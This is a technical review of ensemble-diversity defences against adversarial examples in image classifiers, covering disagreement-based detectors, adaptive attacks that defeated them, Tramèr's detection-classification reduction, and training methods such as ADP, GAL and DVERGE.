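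However, the test attacks were projected gradient descent, which had also been used in training, and two closely related attacks. None of them was adaptive, because they aimed to change the label, not to make the ensemble confident in a wrong one. Bui and colleagues say they did not intend to compete with other detectors.

### Different slopes instead of different answers

Ross and colleagues avoid having to choose unfamiliar inputs at all. They leave the members free to agree on the training data but reward them for changing in different directions as the input moves away from it. Two models are locally independent at a point if the small change that raises one model's output fastest leaves the other's output unchanged. In practice this means that their gradients at that point are perpendicular, so the training adds

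$$\lambda \sum_{\ell \neq m} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos^2\big(\nabla f_\ell(x), \nabla f_m(x)\big)\right]$$

to the usual loss. The squared cosine is 0 for perpendicular gradients, 0.5 for gradients at 45 degrees, and 1 for gradients that point in the same or in opposite directions.

Members can give identical answers even when their slopes are perpendicular, so this term conflicts with accuracy much less than negative correlation learning does. Ross and colleagues got useful diversity over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$. In one series of tests, they trained on the half of each dataset closest to the origin and tested on the outer half. On the ionosphere benchmark, the AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for networks that differed only in their random starts, and the correlation between members' errors fell from 1 to 0.2. The method brought no gain on the sonar benchmark. In predicting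 deaths in intensive care, it helped with 1,000 training cases (0.711 against 0.684) but not with over a million.

The natural-data manifold complicates matters. Suppose natural inputs vary only in $x_1$, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always zero, and take the two models

$$f = x_1 + 10x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad g = x_1 + 10x_3.$$

The two models' gradients are almost perpendicular, with a squared cosine of about 0.0001, yet the models give the same answer on every natural input. Ross and colleagues regard such diversity as spurious, so they project both gradients onto the manifold before comparing them. In this case the projected gradients are identical, and the pair receives the maximum penalty. When no formula for the manifold exists, they suggest estimating it with principal component analysis or an autoencoder.

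That correction suits their purpose of making members generalise differently to new natural data. But the spurious kind of diversity is the useful kind for detecting off-manifold attacks. Lowering $x_2$ changes the output of $f$ but not $g$, so the members would disagree about an attack on $f$, though an attacker could still lower $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. With the projected penalty, members would tend to disagree about genuine inputs they have not seen before, so a detector would raise false alarms.

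Ross and colleagues worked with tables of measurements, not images, and did not focus on attacks. They note that the version without projection relies on the data filling the space near most inputs, which image data doesn't do. The method also took about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary ensemble, because it has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

### Mismatch without a reward for disagreement

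Some detectors don't use a diversity term. *AMDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, combines six classifiers of very different types, including decision trees, linear models and neural networks. It uses the variance of their predictions as one sign of an attack, because a perturbation may affect them unevenly. The diversity comes from the models' design, so nothing in the training controls which inputs they disagree on.

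*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. Ten student networks learn to reproduce the internal features of a larger teacher network that already classifies images. The students train only on clean images, so a large disagreement with the teacher suggests that an input is unnatural.

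If $t$ stands for the teacher's features at some place in the image and $s_n$ for those of student $n$ of $M$, the anomaly score combines

$$e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \|s_n - t\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \|s_n - \bar{s}\|^2,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the students' average. The detector rescales both using clean images, adds them, and averages over the image. The two overlap, because $e$ equals $v$ plus the squared distance between $\bar{s}$ and $t$. But $e$ also catches a case that disagreement alone would miss, in which all the students make the same mistake about the teacher.

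On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the score passed the rejection threshold well before an attack was large enough to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the score passed the threshold only for changes of about 8 to 16 levels per pixel, and by then the classifier was already making more mistakes.

Rojas then tested an adaptive attack designed to fool the classifier while keeping the anomaly score low, with the detector set to reject 10% of clean images. On SVHN, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against this detector and almost always against the three others in the comparison. It failed against every detector on MNIST and had a very high success rate against all of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

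This is student work and needs independent confirmation, though it includes a kind of test that many published defences lack. The favourable results depend on the strength of the attack, which took only 20 steps from a single starting point. Rojas argues that a longer search would be impractical, since trying all the settings on one image already took about 100 seconds on a consumer graphics card, but an attacker targeting one particular image could easily spend longer. The attack could also change each pixel by at most 0.1, which is small for MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25. The failures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are more reliable findings, because a better attack could only make the defence perform worse.

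## When disagreement can and cannot reveal an attack

Suppose the weak version of the off-manifold hypothesis is true, and training has made the members of an ensemble disagree at most points off the natural-data manifold. It still doesn't follow that disagreement will reveal an attack, because an attacker needs only one nearby point where the members agree on a wrong label. Let $c_i(x')$ be the label that member $i$ of $N$ gives to an input $x'$. An attack on an image $x$ with true label $y$ gets past a detector that demands unanimity if there is an $x'$ such that

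$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c_1(x') = c_2(x') = \dots = c_N(x') \neq y.$$

Even ensemble members with nothing in common would sometimes agree. If five members each picked one of ten labels at random at every off-manifold point, all five would pick the same wrong label at about 9 points in 100,000. A defender who tested a thousand random points would probably see none, but an attacker who could test 100,000 would almost certainly find one. Attackers usually search far more efficiently by following gradients, and real members have much more in common because they learn from the same data.

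### Several members in the linear example

The linear example, in which $x_1$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class and 1,000 unused coordinates are always zero, shows how much protection different kinds of diversity give. Write $z$ for the unused coordinates and give member $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = x_1 + w_i \cdot z,$$

where each weight vector $w_i$ has length 3.162, as before. All members agree on natural inputs. Starting from $x_1 = 1$, an attacker can fool any single member with an off-manifold perturbation of length 0.316.

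If all the members have the same weights, that perturbation fools all of them and causes no disagreement. If their weight vectors are perpendicular, the shortest off-manifold perturbation against one member leaves the other members' scores at exactly 1, so the detector catches it. But an attacker who knows about the detector can add up the perturbations for all $N$ members. Because they are perpendicular, the total length is $\sqrt{N} \times 0.316$. For five members this is 0.707, which is still less than 1, the distance to the boundary along the data. If the attacker also lowers $x_1$ by a third, the total length needed to fool five members falls to 0.577. Raising the off-manifold distance to 1 would take ten perpendicular members.

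If every weight is 0.1 with a random sign, the weight vectors of the five ensemble members are nearly perpendicular. In the L-infinity norm, changing each unused coordinate by about 0.027 then fools all five members, compared with the 0.01 needed to fool one.

A transferability test would be misleading here. Attacks made for one perpendicular member never transfer to another, so the ensemble would get a perfect result, even though some short perturbation fools every member.

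The detector works exactly if the weight vectors sum to zero. To make every member wrong, an off-manifold perturbation would have to satisfy

$$1 + w_i \cdot z < 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Adding these $N$ inequalities gives

$$N + \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\right) \cdot z < 0.$$

The sum in brackets is zero, so this would require $N < 0$, which is impossible. So at least one member still predicts the right label, however large the perturbation is. If the attacker also changes $x_1$, the same addition gives $N x_1 < 0$, so all members can be wrong only if the attacker reverses the sign of the coordinate that encodes the class.

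The table gives the length of the shortest off-manifold perturbation that makes a given number of the five members wrong. In the last column, all pairs of weight vectors have the same angle between them.

| Members made wrong | Identical weights | Perpendicular weights | Weights that sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.447 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.548 | 0.775 |
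| 4 | 0.316 | 0.632 | 1.265 |
| 5 | 0.316 | 0.707 | impossible |

The guarantee holds only if the detector rejects every input on which the members disagree. If it accepts inputs with two dissenting members, an attack of length 0.775 goes undetected even when the weights sum to zero.

The weight vectors don't have to cancel perfectly for diversity to help. If their average has length $r$, averaging the inequalities shows that no off-manifold perturbation shorter than $1/r$ can make every member wrong. However, $1/r$ is also the length an off-manifold attack needs to reverse the average of the members' scores. In all three columns of the table, the shortest perturbation that fools the whole detector is exactly as long as the shortest one that fools a plain average that never rejects anything. Diversity makes the informed attacker's task harder in this example, but measuring disagreement adds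 no further protection.

Real networks break several assumptions of the proof. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, while a deep network's slope changes from image to image and along the path of a perturbation, so slopes that cancel at a training image may not cancel a short distance away. The unused coordinates also contain no information about the class, whereas the low-variance directions of photographs may contain some, and forcing the members' responses to cancel there could cost accuracy. Finally, with ten classes the attacker has nine wrong labels to choose from, and the slopes would have to cancel for each of them. (More classes also help the defender, since members that make different mistakes still disagree.)

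### How little random noise samples

Training on random noise, as Bagnall and colleagues did, is a poor way to find inputs on which a member is wrong. Suppose the noise on each unused coordinate is uniform between −0.03 and 0.03. The effects of the noise on different coordinates mostly cancel, so it moves one member's score by only about 0.055 (one standard deviation). The worst perturbation within the same limits moves the score by 3, about 55 times as much. The label flips when the score drops by 1, or about 18 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, fewer than one noise sample in $10^{24}$ would flip it, so training would almost certainly never include one.

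For linear members, even these small movements contain information about the weights. For weight vectors of fixed length, the total squared difference between members' scores on noisy inputs is greatest when the vectors sum to zero. Noise training could therefore find the perfect detector in principle, but the training signal towards it is tiny. Suppose two members have identical weights and use the logistic function to turn their scores into probabilities. Their agreement on a noisy input, measured by the dot product, is about 0.607. Giving them opposite weights lowers it by less than 0.001, whereas making both completely unsure lowers it to 0.5.

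A deep network's response to faint random noise doesn't determine its response to a coordinated perturbation. Training on inputs that an attacker would choose avoids this problem, but only for the attacks found by the search during training.

### When disagreement comes with a guarantee

In one setting from learning theory, classifiers disagree on every input that any of them gets wrong. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines the disagreement region of a set of classifiers as the inputs on which at least two of them give different labels. Suppose a learner keeps every classifier of some type that fits the training data, and answers only where they all agree. If the true labelling rule is one of these classifiers, every answer is correct, because it matches the true rule's label. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label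 Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a version for noisy labels, which keeps every classifier whose error is close to the lowest and answers where those agree.

However, the system rejects every input in the disagreement region, including natural ones. In the linear example, a classifier can have any weights on the unused coordinates and still fit the data, so the rule would reject every input with even one of those coordinates slightly different from zero. Five members are a tiny sample of these classifiers. They reject fewer natural inputs than the full set would, but they also accept some adversarial inputs that the full set would reject, and an attacker can search for those.

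Goel and colleagues study how to reduce unnecessary rejections. Inputs arrive one at a time, an attacker may insert any number of them, and the system learns the correct label after each round. Wrong answers and rejections of natural inputs count as errors, but rejections of inserted inputs do not. If the system knows the probability distribution of natural inputs, the number of errors over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $d^2 \log T$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Without that knowledge, their general result covers only classes with $d = 1$, and the errors grow like $\sqrt{T \log T}$. Knowing the distribution of natural inputs requires even more than knowing the natural-data manifold, which nobody knows for photographs.

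*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this requirement by choosing the disagreeing models after the attacker has acted. The method first trains an ordinary classifier. An attacker who knows that classifier, the training data and the method then supplies a batch of test inputs of any kind, not just small perturbations. The method looks for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on many of the test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they differ. With $n$ training inputs and $n$ test inputs, the error rate on the test inputs and the rejection rate on natural ones sum to at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers.

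This is possible because Goldwasser and colleagues' method searches for a disagreement about the attacker's inputs after receiving them. An ordinary ensemble fixes its members first, so the attacker can study them before choosing an input. Goldwasser and colleagues' method needs a batch of inputs, so it suits a daily review of uploaded images better than a car that has to respond at once.

The bound is also too weak to be useful for large networks. If a network can fit any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is at least 1. Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten letters, using a training set of only lower-case ones. A simple version of their method rejected mostly capitals in one test and, in another, mostly repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong.

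### Detection implies classification at half the distance

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than labelling attacked inputs correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. A detector is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts the clean image with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of it. If a detector is robust on a share $1 - \beta$ of images at distance $\epsilon$, one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects an input and has robust accuracy of at least $1 - \beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

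The classifier runs the detector on an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\epsilon/2$ from a clean image $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input $x'$ that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for $x'$.

To see why this works, take an image on which the detector is robust. The search must succeed, because the clean image is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input, but by the triangle inequality

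$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \mathcal{D}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathcal{D}(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

If a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ accepts such an input, the classifier's label is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input within $\epsilon/2$ of one that it labels differently. This detector may reject more clean images, since it is guaranteed to accept only those on which the classifier was robust.

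The main caveat is that the construction has to find a nearby input that the detector accepts. For a neural network, this is a difficult optimisation problem that no known method reliably solves, so the theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector that does much better than any practical classifier. Tramèr doubts, reasonably but without proof, that unlimited computation would help a classifier this much. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the lower accuracy on new images seems to come from a lack of data, and the construction uses no more data than the detector did.

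The theorem can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far better than any then known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy, counting rejections as successes, against L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector reportedly withstood perturbations of MNIST digits with an L2 length of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed perturbations that large could usually replace the digit with one of another class. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacks used on the others were probably too weak.

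The same check works on Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble, which rejected 99.8% of fast gradient sign attacks that changed each pixel by roughly 8 levels. If it did as well against every attack of that size, that would imply a classifier with about 80% robust accuracy at 4 levels. The best known figure in 2021 was about 79%, so five ordinary networks in 2017 would have matched it. Bagnall and colleagues had already shown that the detection rate fell under their own many-step attack.

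Tramèr's theorem still allows detectors a real advantage, since a detector may handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4 levels per pixel, and one detector had 37% at 8 levels. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, which are visible stickers placed in a scene, because it requires a measure of perturbation size that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for patches does not.

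### What happened when attackers knew about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much weaker than reported even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped substantially only on simple datasets.

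Two of their findings bear on the off-manifold hypothesis. One detector looked for changes along the directions in which natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of an image are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks altered them. These pixels are like the unused coordinates of the linear example. An attacker could avoid detection by changing the image only along directions in which the digits vary a lot. On CIFAR-10, even ordinary attacks produced no detectable difference. Another detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image appeared more typical than the original 80% of the time.

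The most successful of the ten detectors, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured disagreement between random versions of one network. It created these versions with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Carlini and Wagner ran each image through 30 versions and rejected it if the outputs varied too much. This caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack treated the network and the detector as a single model, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. Their second attack sought images that many of the versions would give the same wrong label, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

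The second attack needed perturbations about five times as large as those for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. They compared the attacker's task to making an example that transfers to an unknown model, and suggested that the approach could work if someone could eliminate transfer. Researchers who had stopped testing after the first attack would have reported a fairly good defence.

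He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked ensembles designed to be diverse. One combined a general classifier for MNIST digits with specialists trained on different groups of digits, chosen by which digits attacks tended to confuse. Its designers expected that an attacker couldn't fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. The researchers did so for every image they tried, with randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. Their perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.50, 81% longer than those that fooled a single network.

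Each digit belongs to ten specialists' groups, so eleven classifiers had to agree on the wrong label. In the linear example, eleven perpendicular members would make the off-manifold perturbation $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, times as long. The actual perturbation was 1.8 times as long, about what three or four perpendicular members would give. The comparison is rough because the networks are not linear and differ in robustness, but it suggests that training on different groups of classes left the members with much in common.

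He et al. also tested feature squeezing, which gives one classifier the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. On CIFAR-10, their attack made the three outputs more alike than they are on clean images, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 for attacked images and 0.225 for clean ones.

Combining different detectors did not help much either. Warren He and colleagues built a system that rejected an image if any of three detectors flagged it. They still fooled it on CIFAR-10, with perturbations that were 60% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network but still invisible. One reason is that attacks made to evade one detector often evaded another, at rates from 18% to 96% depending on the pair.

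Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, later combined three other detectors and got the best result in 22 of 24 tests against fixed attacks. They expected the variety to make it hard to fool all three at once, but left adaptive attacks for future work. Given He and colleagues' results, that expectation needs evidence. The combination also failed against an unfamiliar fixed attack in one CIFAR-100 test. When tuned only on the fast gradient sign method, its AUC fell to 0.60 on a many-step attack, while two of the individual detectors scored 0.96 or more.

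### False alarms on rare but natural inputs

Disagreement shows that the training data did not determine an input's label, which can happen without an attack. *Beyond Perturbations* gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which would include no cases of COVID-19. A detector that rejects scans of COVID-19 patients is in one sense working correctly, since the system's answer would be unreliable. But the scans are genuine, and the patients still need a diagnosis.

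Members can also disagree about ordinary inputs. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that deep models often give different predictions because of arbitrary differences in training, such as the random seed. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) propose to detect attacks by comparing a classifier with a second model trained in a fundamentally different way. Their two models agreed on 90% of unperturbed images, so rejecting every image they labelled differently would discard 10% of clean images. The researchers instead flag an image only when the two models' probabilities for the classifier's chosen label differ by at least 0.4. As in the linear example, tolerating some disagreement gives an attacker more room to avoid detection.

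A low average false-positive rate can hide a high rate on unusual inputs. Suppose a detector rejects 1% of common images and 60% of an unusual kind that makes up 2% of inputs. The overall false-positive rate is about 2.2%, which looks acceptable, but the system is of little use to people whose images are of the unusual kind. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven rejection can be harmful when the training data under-represent some groups, and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning. More data would make the ensemble members agree on more natural inputs, but could not cover every rare case.

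Their theory also limits how much false alarms can grow when natural inputs change. The rejection rate on new data is at most the rate on the original data plus the total variation distance, which measures how much the two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If a new camera makes every image distinguishable from the old ones, that distance is 1 and the bound no longer gives a useful limit on false alarms.

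### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector may be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. The adaptive attacks on detectors needed larger perturbations, with increases ranging from slight to about fivefold. This helps if the attacker has to keep perturbations small, for instance because a person checks the images. The perturbations that beat the dropout detector were nearly noticeable on MNIST but invisible on CIFAR-10, where a human check would not have caught them.

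Attackers can fool the dropout detector even with limited access to it. Carlini and Wagner tested attackers who knew how the defender had built the detector but had neither its weights nor its exact training data. The attackers trained a copy on other MNIST digits and designed their attack for the copy. The attack fooled the real system 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when they made the perturbations 15% larger. These attackers still had plenty of similar data and knew the type of defence, advantages that many real attackers would lack.

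Some real attackers don't use such methods. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of people who evade filters for explicit images. It found that they used obvious tricks, such as covering part of a picture with a coloured rectangle, and probably picked them from a fixed list instead of following gradients. A detector might well catch these tricks, because they weren't designed to make an ensemble agree. For filtering explicit images, tests on the tricks people actually use are more informative than tests with small perturbations, but the results would become unreliable if the attackers learned about the detector and adapted.

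Detection has an advantage over correct labelling because a rejection can serve as a warning. If a detector stops 90% of attacks, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Blocking the sender after one rejection reduces that chance to 10% for an attacker with a single account. But if the detector also rejects 5% of clean images, an honest user who sends twenty has a 64% chance of being blocked.

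## Diversity that keeps one perturbation from fooling every member

A defender can also use a diverse ensemble to label attacked images correctly instead of rejecting them. If a perturbation fools one member but leaves most of the others unaffected, the unaffected members outvote it. This doesn't depend on adversarial inputs lying off the natural-data manifold, so it would work just as well against an on-manifold perturbation, which a detector of unnatural inputs would miss.

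A majority vote is easier to defeat than a detector that rejects any input on which the members disagree. With two classes and five members, the vote fails once three members are wrong, while the detector fails only when all five are wrong. The vote, though, never rejects a legitimate image.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive an inequality that connects the two uses. Suppose someone attacks a model $f$ and then shows the attacked images to another model $g$. Let $L$ be the share of these images that a model mislabels, and $H(f,g)$ the share to which the two models give different labels. Then

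$$|L(f) - L(g)| \le H(f,g).$$

If member $f$ mislabels 90% of the attacked images and member $g$ disagrees with it on only 10%, then $g$ mislabels at least 80%. So a member can correct another's mistakes only by disagreeing with it, and a detector could measure this disagreement. But two members can also disagree by giving different wrong labels, which is enough for a detector to flag the image but doesn't make the ensemble's vote correct.

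### Spreading the wrong answers

Even when an attack fools most members, the vote can still be right if their wrong answers differ. Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog fools three of five members, and the other two still answer "dog". If the three all answer "cat", then "cat" wins the vote, but if they answer "cat", "frog" and "ship", then "dog" wins with two votes.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, designed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) to scatter the wrong answers in this way. Let $F^k$ be the probabilities that member $k$ of $K$ gives to the $L$ classes for a training image with true label $y$. The method deletes the entry for $y$ and rescales the remaining ones to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}$, the diversity of the ensemble on that image is

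$$\text{ED} = \det(\tilde{M}^\top \tilde{M}),$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical.

For two members, the diversity equals one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors of probabilities for the incorrect classes. Suppose one member gives 70% to the correct class, "dog", 20% to "cat" and 10% to "frog", and the other gives 70%, 10% and 20%. The cosine is 0.8, so the diversity is 0.36. If one member moves its whole 30% to "cat" and the other moves its 30% to "frog", the diversity rises to 1. Both still give 70% to "dog", so members can differ without misclassifying the training image.

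Training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar{F}) \;-\; \beta \ln \text{ED},$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the members' average prediction and $H$ is entropy. The entropy term is essential. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of every wrong label towards zero, and the determinant depends only on how each member divides that probability, not on how much there is. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the best solution gives 100% to the true label, as in ordinary training. With it, if the wrong labels can be shared out equally among the members, the best probability $q$ for the true label satisfies

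$$\frac{1}{q} = \frac{\alpha}{K} \ln \frac{q(L-1)}{1-q}.$$

For the setting Pang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, with three members and $\alpha = 2$, this gives $q \approx 0.59$. Each member splits the remaining 41% equally among its own three wrong labels, about 14% each. The split can change from image to image, which is why they call the method adaptive. The true label still has the highest probability, but the members are much less sure of it than usual. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests under attack, the entropy term alone produced more than half of the improvement, although it also made the members more diverse.

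The loss applies only to clean training images, and training doesn't test whether members that rank the wrong labels differently on a clean image will also choose different wrong labels when someone attacks it. The defence depends on that assumption. The number of classes also limits the size of the ensemble, because at most $L-1$ vectors with $L-1$ entries can be mutually perpendicular. Ten classes therefore allow at most nine members. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the members can't differ in how they rank wrong labels.

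ADP adds little training time because an ensemble of five needs only the determinant of a five-by-five matrix. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data with five members took 227 seconds, up from 204. The individual networks became slightly less accurate on clean images, with error rates rising from about 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.8% to 6.6%.

Pang and colleagues also used the determinant to detect attacks strong enough to fool the ensemble nearly every time. Training raises the determinant on clean images, so a low value presumably indicates an attack. That would be the reverse of Bagnall and colleagues' detector, which treats disagreement between members as the sign of an attack. Pang and colleagues describe no attack that tried to keep the determinant high.

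### Shrinking the shared adversarial subspace

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, work with the members' gradients instead of their outputs. They define a model's adversarial subspace as the space spanned by the directions in which a small perturbation fools it. To fool the ensemble, a perturbation has to lie where several members' subspaces overlap, so they try to shrink that overlap. They designed the method for black-box attacks that rely on transfer.

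Measuring the subspace directly would be too slow during training, so they use gradients as a proxy. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of member $i$'s loss. If two members' gradients point the same way, a step that harms one also harms the other. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) combines the cosines of the angles between all pairs:

$$\text{GAL} = \ln \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(g_i, g_j)\big).$$

Training adds GAL, with a weight of 0.5, to the members' average cross-entropy. Ross and colleagues' penalty squares the cosines, so it is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, while GAL is even lower when they point away from each other. Two members can reach a cosine of −1, but with five, GAL is lowest when every pair has a cosine of −0.25. The rescaled gradients then sum to zero, as the weights did in the linear example where the detector worked perfectly.

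The logarithm of summed exponentials smoothly approximates the largest cosine, which belongs to the most similar pair. The approximation is loose because cosines only range from −1 to 1. If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the most similar pair gets only 54% of the pressure to change. This may help to explain why *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which trained three members with GAL, found that more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of them.

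A plain sum of cosines, the penalty used by Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, is worse in this respect. The penalty is the same whether four members' gradients are spread as evenly as possible or two point one way and the other two point the opposite way, because the six cosines add up to −2 in both cases. Huang and colleagues combine it with a form of dropout in which each member mostly keeps the units whose activity falls within its own range, so that the members rely on different internal features.

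Kariyappa and Qureshi apply their loss to training images and to copies with Gaussian noise, because they want the members' gradients to differ throughout the region around natural images. Every member should still label the noisy copies correctly, whereas Bagnall and colleagues penalised members for agreeing on noisy copies. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adapting the method to detection by applying GAL without cross-entropy to inputs outside the training distribution, but they did not test this. It might not work well, since members can have different gradients at a point and still give the same answer there.

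GAL is hard to train with rectified linear units because they leave many zeros in the gradients, so Kariyappa and Qureshi use units that let a small fraction of negative values through. Like Ross and colleagues' penalty, GAL requires differentiating the gradients, which Huang and colleagues say generally takes a lot of computation. It also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 88.9% to 84.0% for an ensemble of five residual networks.

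Kariyappa and Qureshi checked whether the subspace had shrunk by building sets of up to 64 perpendicular perturbations, each partly aligned with the gradient, and counting how many fooled the ensemble. Fewer fooled the diverse ensemble than the standard one. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the perturbations follow the ensemble's own gradient, so gradient masking would also make them fail.

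### Training members on each other's weaknesses

DVERGE builds on the non-robust-features account of adversarial examples, the main rival to the off-manifold hypothesis. If attacks transfer because models learn the same fragile patterns, they should transfer less between members that learn different ones. Yang and colleagues extract the fragile patterns that one member relies on and train the others not to respond to them.

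The extraction starts from two randomly chosen training images, say a ship $x_s$ and a dog $x$. Let $f_j^l(z)$ be the activity that image $z$ produces in layer $l$ of member $j$. The method looks for

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The result still looks like the ship to a person, but produces nearly the same activity in member $j$ as the dog does, so member $j$ tends to label it "dog". Every other member $i$ then learns to label it "ship", by minimising

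$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)\right],$$

where $L_i$ is the member's cross-entropy and $y_s$ is the label of the ship. The members take turns to update, and the layer changes at random from one pass through the data to the next.

Yang and colleagues considered a more direct objective, maximising the other members' loss on the label "dog". That loss has no upper limit, so training could keep increasing it indefinitely. They avoided this by training those members to give the altered image its correct label, "ship". They also dropped the usual loss on clean images, because the altered ship is close enough to the original that learning to classify one largely teaches a member to classify the other.

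This resembles adversarial training, but each member trains on images designed to exploit the other members, never itself. A member can therefore keep relying on fragile patterns that the others don't share. These patterns help accuracy on clean images, so Yang and colleagues expected the method to lose less of that accuracy than adversarial training does. But each member stays vulnerable to a direct attack.

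Yang and colleagues compared training times for three small residual networks on one graphics card. Over 200 passes through the data, the standard ensemble took 1.0 hour, ADP 2.0, GAL 7.5, DVERGE 10.5 and adversarial training 11.5. Pang and colleagues measured a much smaller increase for ADP, so the increase probably depends on the implementation. DVERGE also needs more computation as the ensemble grows, because every member trains on images from every other member. Each batch involves 6 such pairings with three members and 56 with eight.

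After this training, attacks on one member rarely fooled the others. Yang and colleagues attacked each of three members with projected gradient descent, changing pixels by at most 0.03, and tried the resulting images on the other two. Between 3% and 6% of successful attacks transferred, compared with 60% to 70% between members trained with ADP. But the method is sensitive to the size of the changes used in training. When they trained five members with changes of up to 0.07, 79% of the attacks on one member fooled a particular other member. They have no explanation for this, and used 0.05 for five-member ensembles.

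### Why different gradients are not enough

A gradient describes a model only near one point. Two members can have perpendicular gradients at an image and still have similar boundaries a short distance away, if their slopes change quickly. *TRS* (2021) therefore adds a requirement that each member be smooth. A model is $\beta$-smooth if, for every label and every pair of inputs,

$$\|\nabla \ell(x_1) - \nabla \ell(x_2)\|_2 \le \beta \|x_1 - x_2\|_2,$$

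where $\ell$ is its loss. A smaller $\beta$ means that the slope changes more slowly, and a linear score has $\beta = 0$.

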